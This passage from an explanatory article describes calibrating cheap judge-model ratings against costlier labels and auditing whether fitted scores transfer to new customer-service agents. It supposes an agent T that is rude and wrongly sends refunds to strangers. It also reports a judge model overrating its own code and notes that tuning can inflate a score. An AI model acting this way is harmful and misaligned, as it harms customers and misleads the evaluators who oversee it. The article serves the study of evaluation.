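In the best case, which used all the prompts and labelled 5% of them (about 250), the method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 throughout. Across all sample sizes and shares of labels, it ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 90.9% for the cheap ratings without any correction. The five systems form only ten pairs, and four of those include the deliberately unhelpful system.

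Isotonic regression alone raised the 90.9% only to 91.8%. The rest of the gain came from adding answer length before fitting the curve, because judge models tend to favour long answers. This fits the invented example, where a better formula could improve the order much more than the curve could.

The correction mattered much more for levels. Without it, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions because they ignored the judge model's systematic error. Even after fitting the curve, intervals that treated it as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to about 95% by adding a prediction-powered correction and refitting the curve on 2,000 resamples of the data.

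These results also help with deciding how many labels to buy. If m is the number of labels and n the number of cheap ratings, the most precise estimate for a given budget has

m / n = √(cost of a rating / cost of a label) × √(σ²_cal / σ²_eval),

where σ²_cal and σ²_eval measure how much uncertainty comes from fitting the curve and from sampling the prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.67, or about 17%. At 5%, some 90% of the variance came from the curve.

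The reference labels in this experiment came from GPT-5, not people. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap model's ratings can predict an expensive model's, but not that either model's ratings agree with users'. Both models come from OpenAI and received identical instructions, so they may well share biases, and agreement caused by those biases would look like accuracy in this test. Landesberg and Narayan explicitly assume that the labels reflect what people value, and their method doesn't cover how to choose them.

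They repeated the test on 257 programming problems, with unit tests as the reference. For two systems, labelling 5% of the answers reduced the error by 18%, and labelling 10% reduced it by 32%. This is better evidence that the method doesn't depend on GPT-5, although unit tests can be faulty too. They left two other systems out of these figures because those systems had failed the check described next.

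Their curve can also mislead when the labelled pairs are unrepresentative. In a separate experiment, the first of two answers was better in 51% of pairs. When it was better in only 30% of the labelled pairs, the curve's estimate of that share was 14 points too low. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity, which allows for such shifts, was hardly affected.

### The transport audit

Suppose a new agent, T, resolves 80% of the benchmark's requests and follows the rules in 90%. The fitted formula predicts that staff will accept 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.78 of its conversations, the same share as for Q. This assumes that the formula fitted to P, Q and R also holds for T.

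A transport audit tests that assumption. Staff label m random conversations by the new agent, and the team calculates the average of label minus predicted value:

gap = [(y₁ − f(x₁)) + … + (yₘ − f(xₘ))] / m.

Here yᵢ is the label for conversation i and f(xᵢ) is the fitted score's prediction for it. The standard error of the gap is s / √m, where s is the standard deviation of these differences.

Staff label 100 of T's conversations and accept 66, so the average label is 0.66. The average prediction is 0.78, which leaves a gap of −0.12. With a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error is 0.045, and the gap is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred audits. The team should not report 0.78, but it can use the labels to report that staff accept about 66% of T's conversations, with a 95% interval of 57% to 75%.

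When the team reads the rejected transcripts, it finds that T is rude. P, Q and R were all polite, so their transcripts could not show how much rudeness counts against a system.

Landesberg and Narayan ran this audit on four systems. Three passed, and the deliberately unhelpful one failed with a gap of −0.31. A gap that large is easy to catch. With T's standard deviation, it would be three standard errors from zero after only 20 labels, while T's own gap would have passed an audit of 50 labels. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. If the labels vary as much as T's, an audit reliably detects only gaps of at least about 18 points with 50 labels, or 9 points with 200. A pass therefore means little unless the team also publishes the interval. Showing that a gap is within 5 points either way would take more than 300 labels.

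In the programming experiment, GPT-4o mini was both the judge model and one of the systems being tested, and its predicted pass rate for its own code was 6.5 points too high. Landesberg and Narayan advise against letting a model judge itself without an audit.

Studies with human ratings also suggest that fitted scores work less well on new users or benchmarks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that PARADISE weights fitted to conversations with novices could not predict the ratings of experienced users. In *Human-Residual Steering*, corrections learned on one benchmark and applied to another usually improved on the uncorrected judge model, but the paper's own method had an average error of 0.850 when transferred this way, compared with 0.473 when fitted on the same benchmark it was tested on.

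### Ranks and levels

The team can state a level for T only if T's own gap is close to zero and most of T's scores lie within the range the labels covered. Landesberg and Narayan refuse to state a level if more than 5% of the scores fall outside that range and the curve is flat at its ends, because the labels run from 0 to 1 and 5% of cases could therefore shift the average by up to 5 points.

A ranking needs something different:

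true difference between A and B = predicted difference + (gap of A − gap of B).

If every agent had a gap of −0.12, all the scores would be wrong but the ranking would still be right. Ranking errors come from differences between the gaps. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) measures how large these differences are for machine translation metrics. It converts each metric's scores to the human scale, calculates the error for each system, and takes the range of those errors.

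T's predicted lead over R is 0.066. If R's gap is zero, the difference becomes 0.066 − 0.12 = −0.054, so R is probably better. But if R's gap also comes from 100 labels, the margin of error is about 0.12, and the team can't rank the two. Landesberg and Narayan could still rank their unhelpful system last because it was far behind the others. When two agents are close, it is simpler to have staff compare the agents' answers to the same requests, which requires no levels.

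### What the average gap can miss

Suppose T sends a refund to a stranger in 1% of its conversations. The fitted score counts each of these as a resolved request with a broken rule and predicts 0.30, while staff accept none of them. This adds only 0.003 to the size of the average gap, too little to notice. A random audit of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of missing these cases entirely. Yet a shop with 10,000 conversations a month would send 100 of these refunds.

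Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that an average gap of zero does not rule out errors in subgroups or at the extremes, and suggest checking the gap separately in each tenth of the score range. That needs many more labels, since ten per group give a standard error of 0.14. The team would do better to search for severe breaches, for example by checking every large refund against the payment records, and to set a separate pass mark for them. If it finds no severe breaches in 300 random conversations, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

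Tuning a system against a fitted score can also raise the score without improving the system. Suppose R's developer tries 50 new prompts, none of which changes the true acceptance rate of 0.71, and each version's fitted score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 50 will typically score about 0.78, because the developer has unintentionally selected the version with the largest upward error. Deliberate tuning to the formula can do more damage, which is why *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* advises against using a learned metric as the only judge in a competition until researchers have studied the risk further.

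Staff can't detect either problem from the old labels, since those describe conversations from before the tuning. They have to label fresh conversations from the version the developer finally chose, and the developer shouldn't see the audit cases in advance.

### When to recalibrate, refit or withdraw

Before each audit, the team should write down the largest gap it will accept, say 5 points. It should repeat the audit for every new agent and after any major update. It should also repeat it at fixed intervals, because customers and staff change too.

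| What the team finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the gap lies within 5 points of zero | Keeps the score |
| The interval includes zero but extends beyond 5 points | Collects more labels and states no predicted level until then |
| The gap is too large, but the score still puts conversations in the right order | Recalibrates: keeps the weights and learns a new curve from fresh labels |
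| The score puts conversations in the wrong order, or the shop changes its rules or its idea of good service | Refits the weights, and adopts them only if they beat equal weights on fresh cases |
| Neither fitted nor equal weights predict staff's choices usefully, developers have found a way to inflate a component, or there is no money for fresh labels | Withdraws the total and publishes only the components |

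A new judge model usually needs recalibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running it on a fixed set of conversations that people have already scored, then shifting and rescaling its scores so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the human scores. This can't change how the model ranks the conversations, so the team should check separately that the ranking is still correct.

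The team has to add politeness as a component of the score, label conversations from all four agents, and fit the weights again. Recalibrating by subtracting 12 points from T's scores would correct its average, but a conversation would still get the same score whether the agent was rude or polite, so T's developer couldn't raise its score by making it more polite.
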